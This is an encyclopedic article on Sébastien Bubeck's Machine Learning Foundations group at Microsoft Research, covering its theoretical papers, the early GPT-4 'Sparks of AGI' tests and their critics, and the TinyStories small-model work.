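# Sébastien Bubeck's Machine Learning Foundations Group at Microsoft Research

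## How the group was assembled and what it studied before GPT-4

The Machine Learning Foundations group was a team at Microsoft Research in Redmond, Washington, led by the French mathematician Sébastien Bubeck. The team is known mainly for an early test of OpenAI's GPT-4 and for the small Phi language models, but Bubeck and his closest co-authors were theorists who published theorems about learning and optimisation for most of a decade.

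A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters step by step until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, which it processes in units called tokens (words or parts of words). Large language models have many billions of parameters; the small ones in the group's later work had between about one and fourteen billion. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to compare models.

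### From the Theory Group to Machine Learning Foundations

Bubeck grew up in a small town outside Strasbourg. He said in a podcast (Microsoft Research, 2018) that he discovered mathematics only at eighteen, in the preparatory classes for France's elite colleges. He wanted to work on the mathematics of the brain, decided that no such subject existed, and turned to machine learning. According to Microsoft Research's record of his career, he was a doctoral student at INRIA in Lille from 2007 to 2010, then a postdoc in Barcelona, then an assistant professor at Princeton from 2011. In autumn 2013 he visited the Simons Institute in Berkeley, where he met Yuval Peres, a probabilist from Microsoft's Theory Group. Bubeck joined that group in 2014.

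The Theory Group soon split in two, as Bubeck (2017) reported that November in a blog post, *Algorithms, Machine Learning, and Optimization*. Nikhil Devanur, Sergey Yekhanin and two postdocs formed an Algorithms group. Bubeck joined the other group, Machine Learning and Optimization, along with Peres, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, Ofer Dekel, Ilya Razenshteyn and Lin Xiao. Dekel managed this group, which was part of Microsoft Research AI, a new organisation under Eric Horvitz. Bubeck also advertised jobs in the post and mentioned a wish to expand into more applied areas of machine learning.

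Bubeck was still a senior researcher in Machine Learning and Optimization in December 2018. The group has the same name in the Microsoft Research profile of his colleague Jerry Li, which refers to autumn 2018 in the past tense. By March 2023, Bubeck's own Microsoft Research profile listed him as the leader of Machine Learning Foundations. No public source gives the date of the change or the reason for it, and it is unclear whether Microsoft renamed the old group, divided it again or built a new one around him.

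The group's people are easier to trace than its formal structure because they began by writing papers together. Ronen Eldan, a specialist in high-dimensional probability, first appears as Bubeck's co-author in November 2014 in Microsoft Research's publication list. He later became a principal researcher in Machine Learning Foundations, and his Microsoft Research profile gave his aim as uncovering the principles behind the success of deep learning. Yin Tat Lee was a graduate student at MIT when he and Bubeck wrote their first joint paper in 2015. He was Bubeck's intern in the summer of 2016 and stayed for a time as a postdoc. By late 2018 he was an assistant professor at the University of Washington, where he continued to write papers with Bubeck. Yuanzhi Li first appears in the list of joint papers in 2018, and Suriya Gunasekar in 2022, with work on how altered copies of training images change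 the features a network learns.

Lee and Li also worked with Bubeck and Mark Sellke, later at Stanford, on a problem called chasing convex bodies. A convex body is a region without dents. In each round a new one appears, and a player must move a point into it without knowing which regions will come later. Since the early 1990s it had been an open question whether the player can always keep the total distance travelled within a fixed multiple of the shortest distance possible with every region known in advance. The people who posed the problem had solved it in two dimensions. In 2018 Bubeck, Lee, Li and Sellke proved that this is possible in any number of dimensions, though the multiple in their proof grew exponentially with the dimension.

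Bubeck thought this sort of work was worth doing. In the 2018 podcast he said that no AI could yet tell people what to cook the next day, and he worried about a machine-learning culture built on claims without a mathematical basis. He preferred old, well-defined open problems because progress on them shows that someone has a new technique, though he conceded that nobody would rush to implement the result.

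### Bandit convex optimisation

The open problem that drew Bubeck into the Theory Group's discussions dated from 2004. It generalises the multi-armed bandit, a model of repeated choice named after slot machines, in which a player picks one option each round and sees only that option's payoff. A website choosing which advertisement to show faces this kind of choice. In bandit convex optimisation, the options form a continuum and the loss is a convex, or roughly bowl-shaped, function of the option. An adversary fixes a sequence of such functions $f_1, \dots, f_T$ with values between 0 and 1. In round $t$ the player chooses a point $x_t$ and learns only $f_t(x_t)$.

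Regret measures how well the player did against the best fixed choice in hindsight:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_t) - \min_x \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x).$$

Over $T$ = 10,000 rounds, a player's regret can reach 10,000. Regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ would be about 100, or 0.01 per round, and this average shrinks with more rounds. The best general method for losses of bounded steepness had regret of order $T^{3/4}$, or about 1,000 here. No method could improve on order $\sqrt{T}$ in the worst case, and for a decade nobody knew whether that rate was attainable.

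*Bandit Convex Optimization* (Bubeck, Koren and colleagues, 2015) showed that it is achievable when the options lie on a line. The bound includes an extra factor of $\log T$, about nine in this example, and an unspecified constant, so the figure of 100 indicates only the scale. The proof doesn't provide a method for achieving it. Bubeck recalled that the result surprised everyone involved.

The proof does not yield a method because it works through a different, seemingly easier game, in which the player knows in advance the probability distribution from which the adversary draws the losses. A generalisation of von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that the hardest version of this game is exactly as hard as the original, so it is enough to find a strategy tuned to each distribution separately. A variant of Thompson sampling, in which the player picks options in proportion to the probability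 that they are best, provides such a strategy. It works because the losses are convex. Without convexity, a loss could equal 1 everywhere except at one secret point, and the player would search forever. A convex function cannot dip at one point without changing over a wide stretch around it, so a choice much worse than the best one also reveals a good deal about where the best point lies. Because there is a limited amount to learn, the total excess loss stays small. The minimax theorem then guarantees that some single strategy handles every sequence of losses, but it does not show how to compute that strategy.

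*Multi-scale exploration of convex functions and bandit convex optimization* (Bubeck and Eldan, 2015) extended the result to any number of dimensions $d$, but with the regret multiplied by $d^{11}$. Solving the game approximately turns the paper's argument into an algorithm, but the running time is exponential in a power of $T$. Elad Hazan and Yuanzhi Li then found an explicit algorithm whose regret and running time both grew exponentially with the dimension.

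Lee's internship led to an efficient method, described in *Kernel-based methods for bandit convex optimization* (Bubeck, Eldan and Lee, 2016). From one observed loss, a player can learn almost nothing about the shape of the function nearby, but can form an unbiased estimate of a blurred version, in which every value is a weighted average of the surrounding ones. The method runs a standard learning strategy on the blurred losses and blurs the player's choices to match. The blur must be chosen so that success on the blurred losses implies success on the real ones. The paper's blur uses a random point $Z$ with the same distribution as $(1-\lambda)Z + \lambda X$, where $X$ is a draw from the strategy's current distribution over options and $\lambda$ is a small fixed weight. Mathematicians had studied a special case of such variables, Bernoulli convolutions, since the 1930s, and Peres, the leading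 expert on them, worked in the next office.

Bubeck described the goal as an algorithm that would work on real data, and the 2016 guarantee is far from that. Its regret bound is of order $d^{9.5}\sqrt{T}$, with further logarithmic factors. Even without those factors, a ten-dimensional problem needs more than $10^{19}$ rounds before the bound drops below $T$, the regret of a player who gets everything wrong. The algorithm may do better than its proof guarantees. The paper's contribution was to show that a polynomial-time method exists, and Bubeck and his coauthors conjectured that $d^{1.5}\sqrt{T}$ was the best achievable rate. *Adversarial Bandit Convex Optimization with $d^{3/2}\sqrt{n}$ Regret* (2026) has that rate in its title, with $n$ for the number of rounds. The other half of the conjecture, that no method can beat this rate, is a separate problem.

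### The law of robustness

By 2021 Bubeck's papers were mostly about neural networks, and the best known addresses a puzzle about the size of these networks. The classical rule is that $n$ equations need $n$ unknowns, so a model with roughly $n$ parameters should be able to fit $n$ data points. Successful networks have far more parameters. They are also often fragile, meaning a tiny change to an image can flip their answer.

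Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, connected the two facts. They measured fragility by the Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which a function's output changes as its input moves. Take $n$ data points, each with $d$ coordinates and a partly random label, and a model with $p$ parameters that fits the labels more closely than their randomness should allow. Then, up to logarithmic factors and a term for the amount of noise,

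$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

When $p$ is near $n$, the function must have a steepness of about $\sqrt{d}$. Reducing that to a constant requires $p$ to reach about $nd$, so fitting the data smoothly takes $d$ times as many parameters as merely fitting it.

The proof uses isoperimetry, the property of many high-dimensional distributions that a smooth function stays close to its average almost everywhere. A given function of steepness $L$ therefore has only about an $e^{-d/L^2}$ chance of matching any one random label, and an $e^{-nd/L^2}$ chance of matching all $n$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^{p}$ distinct functions, so one of them can be expected to match every label only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

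The paper applied the law to MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. Multiplying the two numbers gives 47 million parameters, which is too many because real images of digits vary in far fewer than 784 ways. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law requires roughly one to ten million parameters. In earlier experiments by other researchers, accuracy under small deliberate distortions had jumped from about 10% to about 90% at about 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about three million. Under the classical rule, the threshold would have been in the tens of thousands.

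Bubeck and Sellke called this comparison highly speculative, and the main reason is the effective dimension. For ImageNet, which has 14 million much larger photographs, they guessed a dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the pixel count and concluded that robust models would need $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters, perhaps a hundred times more than existing models had. But they also cited a published estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension. With that figure, the requirement falls to about 560 million parameters, a size that robustly trained networks had already reached. They answered that data confined to a small region can behave as if its dimension were larger, but nobody had measured the relevant dimension.

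The constants are another reason for caution. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) restates the theorem with a factor of 1/512 in its lower bound on steepness. Squaring that factor divides the required number of parameters by about 260,000, so the theorem, taken literally, sets almost no minimum size for an MNIST model. The theorem describes how size must grow with data and dimension, and the estimates for particular datasets are educated guesses based on it.

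The paper proving the theorem won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removed two of the theorem's three assumptions, leaving only the one about noisy labels. Training a large network and then distilling it into a small one does not avoid the trade-off, because this improves it by a logarithmic factor at most. That does not contradict the group's later success with small language models, since the law concerns fitting noise smoothly, not benchmark scores.

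### LEGO

Bubeck's publications show the shift away from bandits. ML Anthology lists six of his papers for 2021, one of them about bandits, and none on bandits after that year. In June 2022, Zhang, Backurs and colleagues, including Bubeck, Eldan and Gunasekar, released *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, an experiment on transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. The paper started from the problem that large models seemed to show basic reasoning, but no one could tell what they had learned or why, because they were trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of text from assorted sources. The team therefore built a task small enough to control completely.

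LEGO stands for Learning Equality and Group Operations. Each example is a shuffled list of assignments such as d = −c; b = −a; c = +b; a = +1, and the model must give the value of every variable. Here a is 1, so b is −1, c is −1 and d is 1. Solving it means finding where each variable recurs and applying the sign, one link at a time. The main experiments used chains of twelve variables. In the most informative one, the researchers gave the model the right answers for only the first six variables during training, then tested it on all twelve to see whether it had learned a rule that extends to the rest of the chain.

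They compared two existing designs. BERT, a language model from Google, has separate parameters in each layer, while a variant called ALBERT uses the same layer repeatedly, like a loop in a computer program. When trained on all twelve variables, both solved new chains reliably. When trained on six, BERT did only slightly better than chance on the seventh, while ALBERT was nearly perfect on the seventh and eighth and had partial success on the ninth. The repeated layer clearly helped, though two or three extra steps is modest generalisation. Varying the number of layers during training improved generalisation further.

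A BERT already trained on ordinary text did much better than one starting from random parameters, even though ordinary text contains no LEGO puzzles. To test whether it was relying on the meaning of the minus sign, the researchers replaced the signs with arbitrary symbols, and its performance did not change. They then examined its attention heads, the components through which a transformer passes information between tokens. Some heads linked each token to its other occurrences and others linked neighbouring tokens, which are the two operations LEGO requires. To test this explanation, they trained a new BERT on random data, with no real text, until its attention followed these two patterns. It gained much of the pretrained model's advantage, so part of what looks like knowledge from pretraining may just be a good starting point for further training.

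The models also seemed to use a shortcut. Freshly initialised ones often solved the last variable in the chain before most of the earlier ones, although working link by link would reach it last. The last variable is the only one that appears once, and its value depends only on whether the number of minus signs is odd or even, so the researchers suspected that the models were counting. When training included the answer for the last variable, which made this shortcut useful, performance fell sharply on the middle of the chain, where training had not included the answers. The researchers concluded that a perfect score on familiar kinds of examples can be a deceptive sign of reasoning.

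Other researchers have kept using the task. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) uses it to prove theorems, and *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (2026) uses it to study shortcuts further. The original researchers also applied their findings to BERT, building the useful attention patterns directly into the model alongside some ordinary attention and retraining it on text. The new model was smaller and faster and scored 88.1 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, against 88.2 for standard BERT.

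Before it saw GPT-4, the team was already training language models and studying how the choice of data affects what they learn. Its method depended on knowing exactly what was in the training set. Within a year, Bubeck, Eldan and Yi Zhang, half of the LEGO paper's authors, had co-written a study of GPT-4, whose training data OpenAI kept secret.

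## How the group tested GPT-4 before its release

In 2022 Bubeck was trying to prove that transformers could never reason. OpenAI's first image generator, DALL-E, had shaken him the year before because its picture of an avocado-shaped chair seemed to merge two concepts, but he still thought that language models only mimicked the web. After a year's work, he met with Bill Gates and Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, and described a problem that he believed no language model could solve. Gates had recently seen a new model from OpenAI and suggested trying it. The model solved the problem immediately. Bubeck told this story in a 2025 Microsoft Research podcast but did not say what the problem was, so it is hard to judge how much the model's success proved.

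The group tested an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI kept secret until March 2023. Bill Gates had challenged OpenAI to build a model that could get top marks in the Advanced Placement biology exam, a test for American high-school students. About six months later, OpenAI demonstrated one at a dinner at his house, and it answered most of the questions well.

Lee took longer to convince. According to *Greetings, People Of Earth*, a This American Life radio programme about the tests, the model reached Microsoft in September 2022. Lee watched a demonstration in Redmond in which it answered a biology question and explained its answer, repeatedly using the word "because". He assumed that a system built on correlations could not follow cause and effect. In *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited*, Lee recalled that he was sceptical when Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI first presented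 the model to him, then annoyed with colleagues who he thought had fallen for it, then worried that Microsoft was about to bet heavily on it. He was amazed only after he had used it himself.

Lee chose a small number of researchers, starting with Bubeck, to investigate the model. They signed non-disclosure agreements. Officially, they were given access to work on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which was about to get a chatbot based on GPT-4. They had about six months with a version that OpenAI had not yet fine-tuned for the public. Because they could not discuss it with anyone outside the project, some of them met every Friday in a conference room to compare results. The secrecy also meant that no outsider could tell them when a puzzle they thought was new had a familiar source.

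### The authors

The tests led to the paper *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence: Early experiments with GPT-4*, published in March 2023. Press accounts such as BigDATAwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023) credited it to the Machine Learning Foundations team, but probably only a minority of its 14 authors belonged to the team.

Bubeck was the lead author, and four of his co-authors, Ronen Eldan, Yin Tat Lee, Yuanzhi Li and Yi Zhang, were established collaborators. Of the four, only Eldan was certainly in the group. Lee and Zhang listed Microsoft Research as their affiliation on a December 2022 paper with Bubeck, but this does not show which team they were in. Li's formal position is also unclear.

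The other nine included some of Microsoft's most senior scientists. They were Peter Lee; Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer; Johannes Gehrke, a technical fellow; Ece Kamar, a Microsoft researcher; Varun Chandrasekaran; Scott Lundberg; Harsha Nori; Hamid Palangi; and Marco Tulio Ribeiro. Lundberg, Nori and Ribeiro were known for software that explains the predictions of machine-learning models.

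### Replacing the benchmarks

A benchmark score means little if the model has already seen the questions, and OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training data. BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks from Google, contains an identifying code that a model should not know if its developers kept the collection out of its training data. GPT-4 could reproduce the code, and Bubeck concluded that it had seen all of BIG-bench. Reproducing the code proves only that some text containing it was in the training data, but that was reason enough to distrust the scores.

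In Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), a podcast recorded that March, Bubeck gave other reasons for abandoning the usual tests. Most were too easy for GPT-4. Tests written for people also leave out some abilities that people are assumed to have. GPT-4 outscored every human user of an online site in a mock interview for a software job at Amazon, but such an interview does not measure whether a candidate will remember today's work tomorrow. GPT-4 would not have, because it started every session with no memory of earlier ones. And many of the tasks that interested the team had no single right answer. If a benchmark contains a human-written film review and the model writes a different one, the difference may be a mistake or an improvement.

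The researchers invented tasks that nobody was likely to have written down before, often by combining unrelated subjects. They asked for a proof in rhyme that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and for a letter from Mahatma Gandhi to his wife supporting an electron's campaign for US president. They gave some of the same tasks to ChatGPT, OpenAI's earlier public model, for comparison. Then they questioned GPT-4 about its answers, or changed the problem and asked again. Bubeck considered this exchange essential because a search engine can also answer hard questions but cannot explain or defend what it returns.

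In one task, the group asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. ChatGPT suggested balancing the nail on the bottle and the eggs on the nail. GPT-4 proposed putting the book at the bottom, arranging the eggs on it in a three-by-three square, and laying the laptop across them, with the bottle and then the nail on top. The square spreads the weight, which is the key to solving the task.

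Some tests were less original. Peter Lee used a version of a well-known puzzle about what people believe, in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, Mark moves it to a box, and both later return. GPT-4 correctly answered that John would expect to find the cat in the basket, and added that the box and the basket think nothing. The extra detail impressed Lee, but similar puzzles are common in print, so this answer is weaker evidence than GPT-4's answer to the egg-stacking problem.

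### The unicorn

The best-known test began one night when Bubeck woke up wondering whether a model trained on text could draw. His young daughter loved unicorns, so he asked GPT-4 to draw one in TikZ, a programming language for diagrams in mathematical documents. GPT-4 wrote a program that drew a crude unicorn with an oval body, four rectangular legs with small hooves, a mane, and a head with a yellow triangle for a horn, all in the right places.

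Kamar suspected that GPT-4 had memorised a unicorn from somewhere. Bubeck was sure that nobody had posted one in TikZ, but the researchers could not inspect the training data to confirm this. Instead, they deleted the code for the horn, turned the drawing to face the other way, and asked a new session of GPT-4 to add the missing horn to the altered program. GPT-4 put it on the head. If it had only recalled the original program, the horn would have landed at the old coordinates, on the wrong side of the picture. GPT-4 had to work out the head's new position from the code.

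This is good evidence against copying. Bubeck went further and said that GPT-4 really understood what a unicorn is. That is harder to establish from one drawing, because GPT-4 might have found the head just by knowing how programs usually represent animals, and one success does not show how often it would succeed with other drawings.

### Planning and new theorems

GPT-4 failed at a kind of arithmetic puzzle that looks much simpler. The solver gets a correct equation and must change one digit so that the total becomes a given number. Bubeck's spoken example was 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 = 588. To make the total 615, the solver must add 27. Raising the 3 by one adds 7, and raising the 7 by one adds 3, but changing either digit alone can't add exactly 27. Raising the last digit of 21 by one does, since 3 × 7 + 22 × 27 = 615. The solver has to test such changes before choosing one.

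GPT-4 produces its answer one token at a time, predicting each token from the text so far, including its own output. According to Bubeck, when GPT-4 did a calculation, it would name a digit more or less at random, get the wrong total, and then make more mistakes in justifying that answer. Asking it to write out each step improved its accuracy, though it sometimes skipped one. It also played tic-tac-toe badly and confidently placed a McDonald's at the wrong gate of Seattle's airport.

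Bubeck said another clear limit was that GPT-4 could not prove theorems that humans did not know how to prove. He thought a later model might, and he imagined one proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with a computer-checked proof that no human could understand. AI has since passed this limit; in 2025 Bubeck cited a paper in which an OpenAI model had helped solve an open problem in statistical physics.

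### Eldan's change of mind

Eldan was one of the sceptics at first. He explained his doubts to This American Life with a story about his wife, a psychologist. When a mathematician described his research to the couple, she replied that he was basically looking at the Johnson graph, a phrase she had picked up from Eldan. She happened to be right, and the man took her for a mathematician. Eldan thought language models were similarly good at producing words that fit the occasion, but that a long enough conversation would reveal their lack of understanding.

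He tested this by talking to GPT-4 about advanced mathematics. Over several days he ran out of arguments that it understood nothing, and he gave up that view. He compared the experience to an engineer seeing a working steam engine for the first time. But he hesitated to call GPT-4 "intelligent" and claimed only that it could accomplish what an intelligent person can.

Eldan's test was sensible for his theory, since he was an expert and could press for details. But it depended on his own judgement of the answers, and outsiders could not repeat it. Peter Lee, who had seen many of the same results, was still unwilling to say that GPT-4 truly understood.

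### Objections to the Sparks paper

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" said that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete version of artificial general intelligence, or AGI. AGI usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. In a passage quoted by The Decoder, the paper said this did not mean that GPT-4 was perfect, came close to doing everything a human can do, or had motives and goals of its own. In the podcast, Bubeck accepted the label "lowercase" AGI because GPT-4 had no lasting memory and could not easily learn new concepts.

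Outsiders could not check the results. The team had used a version of GPT-4 without the public model's safety training, according to a New York Times article reprinted in Khaleej Times as *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*. Microsoft confirmed that the public version was less powerful, so if someone failed to reproduce a result, the difference between the versions could always explain the failure.

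Gary Marcus, a scientist and frequent critic of large language models, called the paper a press release "masquerading as science". He mainly objected that OpenAI had disclosed neither the model's design nor its training data, so nobody could tell whether the model was solving new problems or recalling old ones. He also cited a colleague, Ernie Davis, who pointed out that OpenAI had begun adding users' experiments to its training data, which would spoil even newly invented questions for later tests. The team's changes to the unicorn program partly answer Marcus's objection, because they make recall an unlikely explanation in that case, but they don't address the many other examples in the paper, which runs to about 155 pages.

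Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University accused big companies of using the research paper format for publicity. He noted that the authors had called their approach subjective and informal, and had conceded that it might not meet the standards of scientific evaluation. They presented the paper as an account of their exploration, in support of their view that the technology had made a leap. That description is fair, but a successful example doesn't show how often a model succeeds. A model that solves a puzzle once in ten tries can produce the same example as one that solves it nine times in ten. Kamar acknowledged that the behaviours were not always consistent.

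The definition of intelligence in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* caused a separate dispute. It came from a 1994 editorial signed by 52 psychologists and covers reasoning, planning, solving problems, abstract thought, understanding complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. In *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella* (2023), an episode of the podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna objected to the source. The editorial responded to the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a book about IQ and social class. It endorsed the claim that average IQ differs between racial groups, which Bender called racist.

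Bender also argued that the tests lacked construct validity, meaning that nobody had shown that they measured intelligence in a language model. A bar exam is meant to check what a human lawyer needs to know, and a model's pass may not mean the same thing. She said she had not read the whole paper, but this objection does not depend on its details. The definition of intelligence includes planning and learning from experience, which Bubeck said GPT-4 could not do well. This counts against the paper's own conclusion, which relies heavily on the word "incomplete".

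Other critics found the evidence interesting but thought the conclusion went too far. In Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023), Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, said the paper made "some really over-the-top claims" about interesting phenomena. The psychologist Alison Gopnik warned that people, including experts, readily see complicated machines as human. Even Altman, whose company built GPT-4, said it was definitely not an AGI.

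Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, so it also had a financial interest in the answer. Peter Lee's early worries about that investment suggest he did not at first want to promote the model, but he ran Microsoft Research, chose the testers and co-wrote the paper. He and Bubeck said they had struggled to describe GPT-4's behaviour and settled on "Sparks of AGI" because it would capture other researchers' imagination. The title did capture their imagination, and it also made Sap's complaint about publicity easier to believe.

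### The physics of AI

The experience led Bubeck to a research programme to explain emergence, the appearance of abilities in larger models that smaller ones lack. He said that one of Google's language models could do a little arithmetic at 8 billion parameters, translate at about 60 billion and explain jokes at about 500 billion, and that nobody knew why. He guessed that a model trained on sufficiently varied text could make sense of it only by becoming intelligent, but admitted that it might take decades to find out.

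In *Physics of AI*, a talk at Microsoft Research, Bubeck proposed borrowing two methods from physicists, controlled experiments and simplified mathematical models, with reasoning that need not be fully rigorous. He compared GPT-4 to a waterfall, since a physicist can't explain why water freezes by staring at one and needs a small sample of pure water instead. His example of a controlled experiment was LEGO.

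His example of a mathematical model came from Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues (2022), in *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"*. A threshold neuron ignores any input below a certain size. The researchers wanted to know how a network learns to do that. In their task, each example is a list of $d$ numbers containing random noise, and one number also contains a positive or negative signal. The network must give the signal's sign. It has the form

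$$f(x) = a^- \sum_{i=1}^{d} \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i + b) + a^+ \sum_{i=1}^{d} \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i + b),$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and training adjusts only $a^-$, $a^+$ and $b$. If $b$ is 0, noise from every position enters the sums. If $b$ is −2, inputs between −2 and 2 contribute nothing, while an input of 3 still contributes 1. Training starts with $b$ at 0, so the network has to learn to lower it.

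It learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce a measure of error called the loss. The step size $\eta$ sets how far they move each time. With $d$ = 200, step sizes of 0.000025 and 0.00025 left $b$ almost unchanged. At 0.0025, $b$ fell noticeably, but the loss went up and down along the way and the sum $a^- + a^+$ swung wildly. The runs with smaller steps took proportionally more of them, so $b$ did not stay almost unchanged because those runs stopped too early.

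A simpler problem shows why instability helps. Take a loss that depends only on the product $xy$ and is lowest when the product is 0. Close to the line $x = 0$, with the loss suitably scaled, one training step does approximately this:

$$x \to (1 - \eta y^2)\,x, \qquad y \to (1 - \eta x^2)\,y.$$

When $y^2$ is below $2/\eta$, $x$ shrinks towards zero and $y$ barely changes. When $y^2$ is above $2/\eta$, $x$ jumps across the line and lands farther away. Each jump also makes $y$ smaller, until $y^2$ falls to about $2/\eta$ and $x$ can settle. Training near this boundary is called the edge of stability, and other researchers had observed it in real networks in 2021.

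In the threshold network, $a^- + a^+$ behaves like $x$, and a quantity that falls along with $b$ behaves like $y$. The swings therefore push $b$ down. At the start of training, the curvature of the loss in the swinging direction is $1/(8\pi)$ and the effective step size is $2d^2\eta$. Instability begins when their product exceeds 2, which gives a critical step size of

$$\eta = \frac{8\pi}{d^2}.$$

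For $d$ = 200 this is about 0.00063, which matches the abrupt change in the experiments. Ahn and colleagues proved that $b$ ends up very close to 0 below the critical value and clearly negative above it. Their proof covers an approximation of the network that is accurate early in training. They also saw an unsteady loss alongside falling values of $b$ in larger networks, including one trained on photographs, but did not prove that the cause was the same.

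Bubeck summed up the result by saying that emergence is related to instability in training, which stretches the meaning of "emergence". In the paper, an ability appears when the step size passes a critical value, whereas the abilities that puzzled him in language models appeared as the models and their training data grew. The threshold network may be a useful analogy for those abilities, but the paper does not test the connection.

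After the GPT-4 tests, Microsoft reorganised parts of its research labs and created several groups to pursue these questions, including one under Bubeck. According to its web page, Microsoft Research's *Physics of AGI* aimed to understand how intelligence emerges in large language models and to use that knowledge to improve it. GPT-4 was unsuitable for controlled experiments because the researchers could change their questions but not its training data, so they began training their own language models.

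## How the group built TinyStories and Phi-1

Bubeck and his colleagues had no experience training large transformers when they began building their own language model. In an interview with Turing Post, Bubeck said they also had little data and only a couple of dozen GPUs. Training a leading model at the time typically took at least a thousand GPUs running for weeks. The group could compete only by choosing a subject narrow enough for a small model.

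Eldan had met the same obstacle when he moved from pure mathematics to language models. In *The Tiny Model Revolution with Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said that ideas for improving the models came easily, but testing almost any of them required a huge experiment. Small models took little compute to train, but their text was barely coherent. Li, another theorist, was nostalgic for the years when researchers could train an image model on 50,000 small pictures in a day and still learn something about large models.

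### Stories from random words

In 2023, models with around 125 million parameters could rarely write more than a few coherent words. Eldan and Li (2023), in *TinyStories*, asked whether English was too hard for models this small or whether their training text covered too much. A model trained on Wikipedia has to store a huge number of facts while it learns grammar. To find out, they needed text that contained grammar, facts and reasoning but covered very little of the world. According to Quanta Magazine's *Tiny Language Models Come of Age* (2023), Eldan first planned to use mathematics problems, then thought of children's stories after reading one to his five-year-old daughter.

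The models needed millions of stories, so Eldan had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write them. But language models repeat themselves, a problem that came up again in all the group's later work with synthetic data. When Eldan asked GPT-4 for a short story a thousand times, about one-fifth of the results were about children scared of the slide at the park, even though he had set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, fairly high. According to Li, a model with no further instructions falls back on the most probable story.

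They solved this by randomizing the request. They collected about 1,500 words that a three- or four-year-old would know, and a program randomly chose one noun, one verb and one adjective for each story. It also chose features such as dialogue, a plot twist or a bad ending. Given "thunder", "decorate" and "ancient", and asked for dialogue and a bad ending, GPT-3.5 wrote about a girl decorating her room in an ancient house. Thunder shakes the house until the roof falls on the decorations.

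The paper gives the figure of 1,500 words, Eldan said about 2,000 in the podcast, and Microsoft's 2024 article *Tiny but mighty* gives 3,000. If 1,500 words are split evenly into three groups, there are 500 × 500 × 500 = 125 million ways to combine one word from each. The dataset's roughly two million stories cover the whole vocabulary but can use less than 2% of these combinations, so researchers can test a model on the unused ones.

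### How small a model could write English

Most of the models Eldan and Li trained had between 1 million and 35 million parameters, and each took at most 30 hours to train on a single GPU. In one test, a mean-looking man tells a girl called Katie that he wants her cat, and the model has to continue the story. The model with 1 million parameters kept repeating that Katie wanted to be friends. In the version from the model with 28 million parameters, the man ignored Katie's pleas and ran off with the cat, and she never saw it again. GPT2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, had the man threaten to take Katie to court, then to jail, the hospital, the morgue and the crematorium.

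In another test, the models continued a story about Lily, who likes cats and dogs. Her mother refuses her a dog, so she asks for something else. A model that just repeats the last animal mentioned will write "dog", as the 8.3-million-parameter model did. The 28-million-parameter model wrote that Lily asked her father for a cat.

Ordinary benchmarks need a fixed answer, which a story does not have, so Eldan and Li used GPT-4 as the grader. Each model wrote ten endings for each of about 50 openings. GPT-4 marked every ending as if a student had written it, giving scores out of ten for grammar, creativity and consistency with the opening. For a story about Katie's cat, the smallest model got 2, 1 and 1, and the 28-million-parameter model got 8, 5 and 8. Grammar reached its best level earlier in training than creativity and consistency did. Wider networks tended to know more facts, while those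 with more layers were better at keeping track of the characters.

When grading, GPT-4 may have favoured models trained on its own writing. Chandra Bhagavatula of the Allen Institute for AI raised this with Quanta Magazine and wanted a comparison with human graders, though he thought the bias would matter little when comparing models trained on similar stories. Timothy Nguyen of DeepMind was not surprised that GPT-2 did badly, since it had been trained on very different text and not specialised in children's stories. His point limits the comparison with GPT2-XL, but it doesn't change the main result that a small network can write coherent English if the subject is narrow enough.

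The models might also have memorised their stories. To test this, Eldan and Li cut off 100 training stories after about 40% of the text and had the models finish them. The new endings were mostly very different from the originals, and most of their sequences of four or five words appeared nowhere in the training data. The researchers admitted they could not rule out a subtler kind of copying, in which a model keeps the plot of a known story and changes all the details.

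In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) found that the stories were still formulaic. "Once upon a time" occurred in 59% of them, and there were duplicates and some violent passages. Random words had varied what the stories were about more than how they were told. Finke and colleagues also pointed out that the sizes in the TinyStories models' names leave out the parameters that represent individual tokens. With those included, the 33-million-parameter model has 68 million. The basic method is still used in *Multilingual TinyStories* (2026), a collection of stories in Indian languages, which fills slots in its prompts at random to vary the stories.

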